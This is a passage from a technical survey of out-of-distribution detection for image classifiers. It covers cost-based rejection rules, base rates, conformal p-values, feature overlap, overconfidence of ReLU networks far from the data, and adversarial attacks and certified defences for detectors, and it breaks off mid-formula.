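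Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector misses the classifier's errors on in-distribution inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated one on 54 combinations of outlier set and network. In the 18 combinations with new classes, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%, and it did worse on covariate shift and adversarial attacks. This share depends on how common outliers are. For a classifier that mislabels 5% of in-distribution inputs, a perfect detector catches 95% of the errors when half of all inputs are outliers from new classes, but only 17% when one input in a hundred is.

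Which detector looks best can also depend on whether the standard is catching errors or catching outliers. Of six detectors, Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features, caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at catching outliers. The other five used the threshold with the best F1 score (a balance of precision and recall), and a developer could not find that threshold without labelled test data.

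Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same standard to ImageNet classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labels 36.2% of the restyled images in ImageNet-R, while a CLIP version correctly labels 60.6%, so whether a detector should reject a given drawing depends on the classifier. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts this standard and notes that classifiers often mislabel some of their own training data.

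Averly and Chao compared five post-hoc scores and found that the maximum softmax probability was best at detecting images that the network misclassified, whichever network they used. It also did best in the failure-detection tests of *ImageNet-OOD*. Errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate classifiers, but a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was more accurate than many of the other networks and its errors were harder to detect.

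The opposing view is that unfamiliar inputs matter even when the predicted label is right. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts make the classification task ill-posed even though the classes stay the same, and that a system should then discard the prediction as unreliable. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system deployed at night, when the categories may be familiar but accuracy is likely to drop. A hospital might also want to know when its scans come from a new machine, even if the predicted labels are still correct.

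Judging by errors is also less clear-cut than Guérin and colleagues suggest. They ask whether one of their heavily brightened images still shows a dog. If it doesn't, there is no correct label to compare with the prediction. Their standard works best when every known object has a definite label and the user needs only that label.

With existing scores, a developer can't set a threshold that rejects every new-class image and accepts every corrupted image that the classifier labels correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that, for all seven detectors in one of its analyses, a threshold that rejects a large share of new-class images also rejects many of those corrupted images.

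### A rule from costs

Much of this disagreement is about what each mistake costs. Suppose that accepting an in-distribution input with the wrong label costs c_err, accepting an outlier costs c_out, and rejecting an in-distribution input costs c_rej. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs for an input x with top class probability m are then

accept: p(i|x)·(1 − m)·c_err + p(o|x)·c_out

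reject: p(i|x)·c_rej

where p(o|x) = 1 − p(i|x). The best rule rejects when accepting costs more. Dividing by p(i|x), this means rejecting when

(1 − m)·c_err + [p(o|x)/p(i|x)]·c_out > c_rej

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule in different notation. (Selective classification means abstaining on inputs that the classifier is likely to mislabel.) The paper uses the density ratio p(x|o)/p(x|i), so its outlier cost also absorbs the odds λ of meeting an outlier, and it scales the three costs to sum to one.

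Two older rules are special cases. If c_out is zero, the system rejects when 1 − m exceeds c_rej/c_err. This is Chow's rule, the standard rule for selective classification. If c_err is zero, the system thresholds the density ratio.

Chow's rule alone can fail badly on outliers. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to each of three known classes, but may instead belong to a fourth class absent from training. The ideal m is 1/3 whether the chance of the fourth class is 1% or 99%, so thresholding m gives the same decision in both cases.

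The table applies the cost rule to the earlier inputs A (a clear dog), B (a photograph too blurred to identify) and C (a sharp wolf), with c_out = 5 and c_rej = 0.5. The last two columns give the left-hand side of the rule.

| Input | 1 − m | Odds of being an outlier | c_err = 1 | c_err = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.053 | 0.28, accept | 0.26, accept |
| B | 0.58 | 0.053 | 0.84, reject | 0.26, accept |
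| C | 0.03 | 1.5 | 7.53, reject | 7.50, reject |

Bitterwolf and colleagues write that including m "introduces a bias" when training and test outliers come from the same distribution. That is correct if the only aim is to separate outliers from in-distribution inputs (c_err = 0). If errors on in-distribution inputs also matter, leaving m out is a mistake, because the score s1 gives A and B the same value and no threshold on it can accept A and reject B.

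The right way to combine the two quantities depends on the costs. So far, rejecting an outlier has been free. If a person reviews every rejected input, outliers cost c_rej to reject as well, and the rule becomes to reject when

p(i|x)·[m − (1 − c_out/c_err)] < (c_out − c_rej)/c_err

The left-hand side is a score that reproduces all three scores from training with example outliers. If c_out equals c_err, it is s2. If c_out is (1 − 1/K) times c_err, it is s3 without the added constant 1/K. As c_out becomes much larger than c_err, the ranking it gives approaches that of s1. With ten classes, s3 suits a system in which accepting an outlier is 90% as bad as mislabelling an in-distribution input. When outliers are far more dangerous than ordinary errors, as a new disease may be, both s2 and s3 give too little weight to p(i|x).

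### Estimating the rule

Like s2 and s3, the cost rule needs accurate values as well as a good ranking. Narasimhan and colleagues replace the density ratio with an existing detection score and m with the maximum softmax probability. They prove that the extra cost over the ideal rule is small if the estimates of the class probabilities and of p(i|x) (at equal mixing) are accurate.

An earlier method, SIRC, multiplies a shifted confidence by a fixed function of the detection score. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that this does not generally match the best rule. The rule with paid reviews is also a product, so multiplying can be correct, but the second factor has to be p(i|x).

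They measured the average loss on accepted inputs over a range of rejection rates, using test sets that were half outliers. For a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as outliers, the loss was 0.318 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.270 for the better version of SIRC, and 0.204 for their rule with a residual like ViM's as the detection score. With textures as outliers, the same rule did worse than the maximum softmax probability, with a loss of 0.461 compared with 0.350.

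The results on ImageNet depended even more on the detection score. The rule was the best method on five of eight outlier sets when it used the residual, but it was worse than the maximum softmax probability on all eight when it used the L1 norm of the features. Neither score estimates a density ratio, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either to work.

Unlabelled deployment data can supply a better estimate. As explained earlier, a discriminator between training images and a mixture of in-distribution inputs and outliers ranks inputs correctly, but its values are on the wrong scale. If a share π of the mixture is in-distribution, the ideal discriminator gives

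p(x|mixture)/p(x|i) = π + (1 − π)·p(x|o)/p(x|i)

For an input that is certainly not an outlier, the last term is zero and the output is π. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore estimate π by averaging the output over held-out in-distribution images, then solve for the ratio. With π = 0.9, an input whose density is ten times as high under the outlier distribution as under the in-distribution one gives an output of 1.9, from which they recover the ratio of 10. When outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers made up a tenth of the mixture, this method had the lowest cost on five of seven sets. The versions without outlier training often did better when the outliers in the mixture came from a different dataset.

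### Base rates

Take a detector with an FPR95 of 20% and a stream of 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are outliers. The threshold rejects 5% of the 9,900 in-distribution inputs, which makes 495 false alarms, and it catches 80 of the 100 outliers. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are right. The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

| Outliers among 10,000 inputs | False alarms | Outliers caught | Share of alarms that are right |
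|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 495 | 80 | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 800 | 64.0% |

In the middle row, half of the alarms would be correct only if the detector caught the same 80 outliers while rejecting just 0.8% of in-distribution inputs. Some false alarms are still useful, because the classifier would have mislabelled those inputs.

The cost rule's decisions also depend on the base rate of outliers. The probabilities for A, B and C assume that outliers are as common as in-distribution inputs. If outliers make up only 1% of inputs, C's odds of being an outlier fall from 1.5 to 0.015. With c_err = 1, the left-hand side is then 0.11, so the system should accept C, the wolf, and label it "dog". It should still reject B, because B's class is uncertain. It should reject C only if the cost of accepting an outlier is above about 31, rather than 5.

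Developers who can't put numbers on the costs may find it easier to limit the share of inputs that the system rejects. Narasimhan and colleagues' method can also take such a limit, together with the relative cost of accepting outliers. If reviewers can handle 500 of every 10,000 inputs, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the scores of recent inputs, and finding it requires no labels. But a 5% limit forces the system to accept some outliers whenever they make up more than 5% of inputs, however well it detects them.

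### Thresholds from held-out data

The usual procedure is to score a set of in-distribution inputs that were not used in training and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of their scores. About 5% of future in-distribution inputs will then score below the threshold, provided they come from the same distribution. The procedure requires no outliers and no estimate of how bad each kind of error is.

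A developer who wants the detector to reject inputs that the classifier mislabels should set the threshold using only the held-out inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose the classifier labels 800 of 1,000 held-out inputs correctly, and the usual threshold rejects 50 inputs, or 5% of the total, of which 35 are mislabelled and 15 are correctly labelled. The developer can raise the threshold until it rejects 40 correctly labelled inputs, which is 5% of the 800, and the detector will then reject more outliers too. In Averly and Chao's tests with a ResNet-50, this change lowered the share of new-class images accepted under all five scores. The maximum softmax probability improved the most and performed about as well as the newer scores.

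Guérin and colleagues apply the same idea when fitting the detector. Their ResNet-34 misclassifies 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a few such images can greatly enlarge the boxes used by Outside-the-Box. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

A single threshold can also reject some classes more often than others. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) shows that the largest logit has a different distribution for each predicted class. Suppose a threshold rejects 9% of cats and 1% of trucks. The overall false alarm rate is 5% if the two are equally common, but rises to 7.4% if cats become 80% of the inputs. Guarrera and colleagues warn that an attacker could send many inputs from a class with frequent false alarms,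 which may lead the operators to make the detector less sensitive.

They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, set at the 5th percentile of the held-out scores in that class. In the example, both rejection rates become 5%, so changing the mix of cats and trucks no longer changes the overall rate. This holds only approximately when the classifier makes mistakes, because changing the mix of true classes then also changes which images are assigned each predicted label.

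Per-class thresholds need much more data than a single threshold. With 10,000 held-out images and 1,000 classes, each threshold is estimated from about ten images, which is too few to estimate a 5th percentile. Equalizing false alarm rates across classes also doesn't generally minimize total cost. If p(i|x) and m were exact, the same cost rule would apply to every class, and it would reject a larger share of cats than of trucks if cats were harder to tell from outliers. Separate thresholds help most when the score's scale differs between classes.

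### What conformal p-values guarantee

Conformal p-values make the held-out procedure exact for a finite number of inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare the score of a new input with those of n held-out calibration inputs:

u(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The system rejects x if u(x) ≤ α. If three of 99 calibration inputs score no higher than x, then u(x) is 0.04, and the system rejects x at α = 0.05.

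If x is in-distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties), so the probability of rejecting it is at most α. This bound holds for any score and any distribution of in-distribution inputs, as long as the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. For a fixed calibration set and a continuous score, the false alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. At α = 0.05, the rate's standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 calibration inputs and 0.7 with 1,000. Stricter thresholds need more data. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 calibration inputs, a test designed for a 1% false alarm rate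 can easily have an actual rate above 1.5%.

They also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The guarantee is stronger, but the test catches fewer outliers.

The false alarm guarantee doesn't determine how many outliers the detector will catch. A score made of random numbers also gives valid p-values, and a 5% test on it catches about 5% of outliers. The value u(x) is not the probability that x is in-distribution, because that probability depends on the outliers and their base rate. The guarantee covers in-distribution inputs as a whole, not each class, and it no longer holds if their distribution changes after calibration. *ConfHit* (2026) points to extensions for covariate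 shift.

When many inputs are tested against one calibration set, their p-values are not independent, because an unusually high-scoring calibration set lowers all of them together. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues prove that, with three test inputs for every calibration input, Fisher's test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 20.5% in large samples.

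The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this dependence, and it addresses the base-rate problem by limiting the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. For 10,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, it sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.10 × k/10,000, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. The limit again holds on average over calibration sets. Flagging 80 inputs requires their p-values to be at most 0.0008. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the calibration set must contain at least 1,249 inputs. With exactly 1,249, all 80 flagged inputs would have to score below every calibration input.

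## Where detectors fail, on natural inputs and under attack

A threshold with a known false alarm rate cannot catch an outlier that scores like an ordinary input. Li and colleagues argue that such outliers are inevitable for a detector built on a classifier trained only on in-distribution data. A network that separates cars from trucks has to learn features that differ between them, but its loss does not reward features that would distinguish a dog from both. If the dog shares the features that mark trucks, the network will confidently label it "truck".

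In their view, no new scoring formula can fix this mismatch, because neither feature distance nor class uncertainty is p(i|x), the probability that an input x is in-distribution. How much the mismatch matters depends on how often real outliers have familiar features or an obvious class, and most of their experiments measure that frequency.

### Outliers with the same features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three of CIFAR-10's classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. To distinguish cats from vehicles, the network probably needed little more than features common to animals, which dogs also have.

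Output scores depend on the same features and fail in the same way. In another experiment, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks.

With two or three classes, a network needs very few features, so these are extreme cases. A network that also has to separate cats from dogs, deer and horses must learn finer distinctions.

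Li and colleagues measured the overlap in larger networks, using features from two ResNets and two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet. For each outlier set, they trained a linear classifier to separate in-distribution features from those of the outliers and tested it on held-out examples. An ordinary detector isn't trained on labelled outliers, so they treat this classifier's AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could reach. On the harder outlier sets, the AUROC was clearly below 1, and they call the shortfall irreducible.

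A linear classifier's AUROC on a network's features only bounds how well linear scores can detect outliers. Suppose there is one feature, with two equally common known classes at −1 and +1 and all outliers at 0. A linear score can only rank inputs from left to right or from right to left, so its AUROC is 0.5. The distance to the nearest class mean separates the two groups perfectly, because it is 0 for every in-distribution input and 1 for every outlier. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are also nonlinear in the features, so the linear classifier's AUROC does not limit theirs.

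The test can still help a developer who has some outliers diagnose why a detector fails. If a classifier trained on the features separates the outliers well from in-distribution inputs and the detector does not, the features contain the necessary information but the score doesn't use it. If even a flexible classifier fails, the network needs different features. It could learn them through training on more classes, broader pretraining or training with example outliers that resemble the expected ones.

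### Useful directions that are unknown in advance

Even when the features contain the necessary information, it may lie in a few directions out of hundreds. Li and colleagues tested how much the Mahalanobis distance loses by using all of them:

1. Run principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the in-distribution and outlier features together.
2. Keep the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gives the best AUROC on those outliers.
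3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance in these directions only.

This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier trained on labelled outliers.

With a small Vision Transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. Because the useful directions depend on the outliers, better covariance estimates can improve detection only to a limited extent. On the Vision Transformers, ViM also gave at most a negligible improvement over the plain distance on ImageNet-OOD.

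The 10 points are an optimistic estimate of what a developer could gain, because Li and colleagues used outliers from the test distribution to choose the directions and how many to use. A developer who can collect even a modest sample of likely outliers could choose directions the same way, then check the choice on other outliers. Unlabelled inputs from deployment might also work if they contain enough outliers to affect the result.

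### Ambiguous images and confident outliers

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes. A photograph of a desk may contain both a laptop and a mouse, and a softmax that divides its probability equally between them has a top probability of 0.5, even if the scene is familiar. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the images with more than one valid label. The networks were much less certain about these images than about the rest of ImageNet, and the output scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD images with AUROCs of only about 0.6.

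A system that accepts any valid label has no reason to reject such images, and a multi-label classifier would suit it better than a softmax. If the system needs one particular label, rejecting the desk image may be right for a different reason, under the cost rule in the previous section.

Networks can also label outliers very confidently. Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, using ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist as outliers. Detectors based on the maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the outliers on average, and those based on the maximum logit, the energy score or entropy each averaged above 60%.

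The two problems make each other worse. To accept 95% of in-distribution images, a detector needs a threshold low enough to include many of the ambiguous ones, so it also accepts every outlier that the classifier labels with moderate confidence.

Two of their examples are weaker than they look. All the output scores were close to chance on the "striped" class of the textures set, but some images in that class show known objects such as zebras. They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The outliers were sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, and the scores accepted 95% to 96% of them, about as many as a random score would. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data and differs only in the source of its text, so a developer who cares about new classes would want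 the detector to accept these pairs.

### Uncertainty about the network's parameters

A common proposal is to measure how uncertain the network's parameters are. Instead of one network, the developer uses a distribution over parameter values, or a handful of networks trained from different starting points (an ensemble). The entropy of their averaged prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

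The disagreement term is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. If two networks give a two-class input probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy 0.693. Each network's own entropy is 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. If both networks give (0.5, 0.5), the entropy of the average is still 0.693, but the disagreement is zero. Researchers who use this term hope that networks will disagree about outliers, as in the first case, but will all give similarly uncertain predictions for ambiguous photographs.

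Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited in-distribution data, no uncertainty about the parameters remains, so the disagreement vanishes even though outliers still exist. They demonstrated this with a linear layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks from ResNet-18 features, using a Gaussian approximation to the distribution of the layer's weights. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection by maximum softmax probability worsened, approaching that of a single fixed network.

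The mathematics of such a layer explains the contraction. With two classes and n training examples, the variance of an input's logit is roughly

v(z) = zᵀ(Λ + nA)⁻¹z

where z is the feature vector, Λ describes the prior assumption about the weights and A is the average information per training example. If the training features vary in every direction, v(z) approaches zᵀA⁻¹z / n. A hundred times as much data therefore leaves a hundredth of the variance, too little to affect the averaged softmax.

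However, the factor 1/n is the same for every input, so shrinking does not by itself change how v(z) ranks inputs. For large n, v(z) ranks them in the same order as zᵀA⁻¹z, which is much like a Mahalanobis distance measured from the origin. The experiment tested the averaged confidence, which does lose this information. A developer with an ensemble may detect out-of-distribution inputs better by scoring the disagreement directly.

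The collapse is also less certain for a whole network than for its last layer. More photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks need not make separately trained networks agree on inputs unlike any of these, because the training loss does not constrain their outputs on such inputs. Li and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that disagreement is a different quantity from p(i|x). An outlier with the same features as an ordinary photograph of a dog will cause no more disagreement in the last layer than that photograph does, however large the training set is.

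### What larger models leave unsolved

Larger networks with broader pretraining learn more features, which should reduce the overlap. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The largest was the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, a Vision Transformer pretrained without labels on an internet-scale collection of images. A linear classifier using its features still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and this gap shrank very slowly as models grew.

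Contamination could also explain a remainder of this size. By the earlier calculation, even a perfect detector would lose 5 points if 10% of ImageNet-OOD's images contained known objects.

The choice of score also remained a problem. Li and colleagues took the best of six detectors for each model, and it still performed worse than the linear classifier. Using outlier data to choose the directions closed much of the gap.

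Scale helped at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet-OOD, moving from a ResNet-50 to ViT-G/14 reduced the share of outliers accepted from 77% to 56% with the maximum softmax probability, and from 80% to 45% with the maximum logit. These are large gains, but a detector that accepts 45% of outliers is still a poor safeguard.

In a wider comparison of 54 models, AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K did markedly better than others of similar accuracy, but they had already trained on the supposed outliers, because ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K. Li and colleagues still recommend broad pretraining for detectors built on classifiers. It works best when the pretraining data covers the kinds of object the system will have to reject.

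### High confidence far from the data

An input can also be unlike any photograph, for example when a faulty sensor returns values a hundred times too large. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type that sets negative activations to zero, become almost completely confident on such inputs. The theorem also covers the leaky ReLU variant and most standard layers, including convolutions.

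Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, so that it moves along a ray away from the origin. The proof has four steps:

1. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every neuron is either active or inactive throughout, so the logits are affine functions of the input (a linear function plus a constant).
2. These regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region and stay there.
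3. In that last region, the logits are f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k for fixed vectors v_k and constants a_k.
4. The class with the largest slope v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose the slopes for three classes are 2, 1.5 and 0, and the constants are zero. The top probability is then 0.57 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The result holds for almost every direction x, provided only that no two classes have identical vectors v_k in any region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that ordinary training would violate this condition.

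ODIN divides the logits by a temperature of 1,000, but this only means that α must be 1,000 times larger. The maximum logit and the energy score also fail if the mean logit stays near zero, as it does after ordinary training with weight decay, because the largest slope is then positive and both scores grow without limit as α increases.

In the last region the features are also affine, z = αu + d, so as long as u is not zero, the Mahalanobis distance in feature space grows with α² and the detector rejects the input. Scaling features to unit length removes this protection, because the direction of z approaches that of u, which may be close to the feature direction of an ordinary training image.

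The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much scaling is needed before the effect appears. They multiplied images of uniform noise by α until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values back to the valid range and measured confidence again. The table also includes networks trained with ACET, their method for lowering confidence away from the training data.

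| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: median α needed | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Ordinary training: above 95% confidence after clipping | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| ACET: median α needed | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| ACET: above 95% confidence after clipping | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Checking that inputs lie in the valid range would catch the scaled images but not the clipped ones, which are valid images that ordinary networks still label confidently.

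ACET trains the network on noise images as example outliers, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. Before each training step, it alters the noise to make the network as confident as possible, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3, and trains on the result. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 3.5% for noise altered in this way, and adding unaltered noise to the training data gave 3.2%. ACET raised it to 99.9% without a loss of accuracy. It also raised AUROC on SVHN from 85.0% to 98.1%, but AUROC on CIFAR-100 stayed at about 85%, because noise, altered or not, is a poor substitute for photographs of other objects in training.

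### Small deliberate changes

An attacker can change a detector's score substantially with only a small change to the input. ODIN moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score to help detection, but the same step also works as an attack. If ε is 8/255, or about 0.03, and the score's slopes with respect to the pixel values average 0.1 in size, changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image moves the score by nearly 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Attacks usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many such steps, recalculating the slopes each time and keeping every pixel value within ε of its original value.

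An attacker can raise an outlier's score to get it past the detector, or lower the score of a legitimate, in-distribution input so that the system rejects it. The second attack could help someone overwhelm the human reviewers. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reported early on that leading detectors can "fail catastrophically" under both attacks. The paper proposed ALOE, which trains like Outlier Exposure but on attacked versions of the in-distribution images and the outliers.

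*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) re-tested ALOE and other defences with ε = 8/255. The table shows AUROC in percent for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over several outlier sets.

| Detector | No attack | In-distribution images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, maximum softmax probability | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
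| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The Mahalanobis distance separates outliers from in-distribution images nearly perfectly when there is no attack. When the attacker can change both kinds of image, every outlier scores as more in-distribution than every in-distribution image. ATOM, the mining method that perturbs its example outliers, has no defence against changes to in-distribution images.

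Azizmalayeri and colleagues trace earlier claims of robustness to weak tests. Some papers allowed changes of only 1/255, rather than 8/255. Others attacked the classifier's label and then checked whether the detector still worked. OSAD, a defence tested this way, had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack targeted the label and 54.4% when it targeted the detection score.

### Training against attacks

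ATD, in the last row of the table, is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method. It starts from a feature extractor already trained to classify attacked images correctly. A discriminator learns to separate in-distribution features from outlier features. Some outlier features come from attacked photographs of food, and the rest come from a generator trained to fool the discriminator. The in-distribution images are also attacked during training.

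ATD depends heavily on its robust feature extractor. Replacing the extractor with an ordinary one lowered the AUROC with both groups attacked from 69.3% to 2.9%. A discriminator cannot be stable if tiny changes to the image cause large changes in its inputs. Without attacks, ATD scores 94.3%, and several undefended detectors score higher.

All the figures measured under attack are upper limits, because a better attack could only lower them. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) explain in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* why this is a particular problem for detectors. Training makes the score nearly flat around outliers, so its gradient can be exactly zero, which stops a gradient attack even though a harmful change exists nearby. They therefore combined several attacks, with up to 500 steps, many starting points and a gradient-free method.

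With ε = 0.01, they lowered ATOM's AUROC on attacked outliers to between 20% and 24% on three sets of photographs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 44.7% with ε = 8/255, about three times as large. The two tests use different networks and outliers, but smaller changes should be easier to withstand, so the difference suggests that the 2022 attack did not exploit all of ATOM's weaknesses. ATD's figures come from a similar attack, with 100 steps and one random starting point, and may also be too high.

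### Guaranteed bounds

A certified detector has a proven limit on its score, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks have been tried. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every activation, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this in every layer gives a limit on the final output that holds for every allowed change to the image.

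The limits become loose in deep networks because interval arithmetic does not track how activations are related. If a and b are always equal and lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then a − b is always zero, but the computed limits are −0.2 and 0.2. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced GOOD, which trains a whole classifier with such limits. Its guarantees carried over to outlier datasets that it had not trained on, and the paper claims almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But a year later, the same three researchers (Meinke and colleagues) put GOOD's accuracy at 91%, far below that of an ordinary network, and reported that the method does not scale to harder tasks.

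Their replacement, ProoD, certifies only a small binary discriminator and leaves the classifier free. It combines the two as

p̂(k|x) = p̂(i|x) p̂(k|x,i) + (1 − p̂(i|x))/K

This is the form that Outlier Exposure has at its ideal solution, but here separate networks supply the two quantities. An attacker may push the classifier's confidence all the way to 1, and the combined confidence still cannot exceed

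1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (largest p̂(i|x′) for any allowed change x′)

With ten classes and a certified limit of 0.2 on the discriminator, the limit on the confidence is 0.28.

The table gives results in percent for CIFAR-10 with SVHN as outliers, when the attacker can change each pixel of the outliers by up to 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack of this size.

| Detector | Classification accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack found | Guaranteed AUROC |
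|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4 | 99.3 | 4.6 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.6 | 94.4 | 24.1 | 0 |
| GOOD (one of two versions) | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD classifies as accurately as the plain classifier and, without an attack, detects out-of-distribution inputs about as well as Outlier Exposure. Its performance under the strongest attack is within a point of the guaranteed minimum, so a better proof could raise that minimum very little. GOOD performs better than ProoD under attack, but its guarantee covers only half of that performance.

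The guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is barely better than the 50% of a score that ignores the image, which is also immune to attack. On CIFAR-100, ProoD's guarantees for photographs were only 17% to 23%. On nine animal classes from ImageNet, they were higher, between 57% and 67% for flowers, aircraft and cars. Meinke and colleagues also report that no method they examined, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee on FPR95.

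Part of the reason is a trade-off that the developer can adjust. Before training the classifier, Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to the discriminator's log-odds, which amounts to assuming that outliers are rarer. For CIFAR-10, they chose Δ = 3, which multiplies the odds of being in-distribution by 20. This raises the certified limit from 0.2 to 0.83 and the limit on the confidence from 0.28 to 0.85, but it also makes the discriminator interfere less with the classifier on ordinary inputs. On its own, the discriminator had a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6% on SVHN, but only 72.6% without an attack.

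ProoD also removes the overconfidence far from the data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU features that feed it cannot be negative. Along a ray where these features keep growing, the discriminator's log-odds fall without limit, so p̂(i|x) goes to zero and every class probability approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found that the features kept growing in every case they checked.

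None of this protects in-distribution images. Meinke and colleagues leave them out deliberately, because robustness there lowers accuracy and because a legitimate image with an adversarial perturbation could reasonably count as an outlier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider the omission a serious gap. ProoD covers the important case for a system whose main risk is accepting outliers, but it doesn't help if an attacker could benefit from causing false alarms.

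### Smoothing with random noise

Interval bounds need a specially trained network. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, obtain a bound for any classifier by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the input. The average changes slowly as the input moves. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of length ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) can raise any averaged class probability by at most

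√(2/π) × ‖δ‖ / σ

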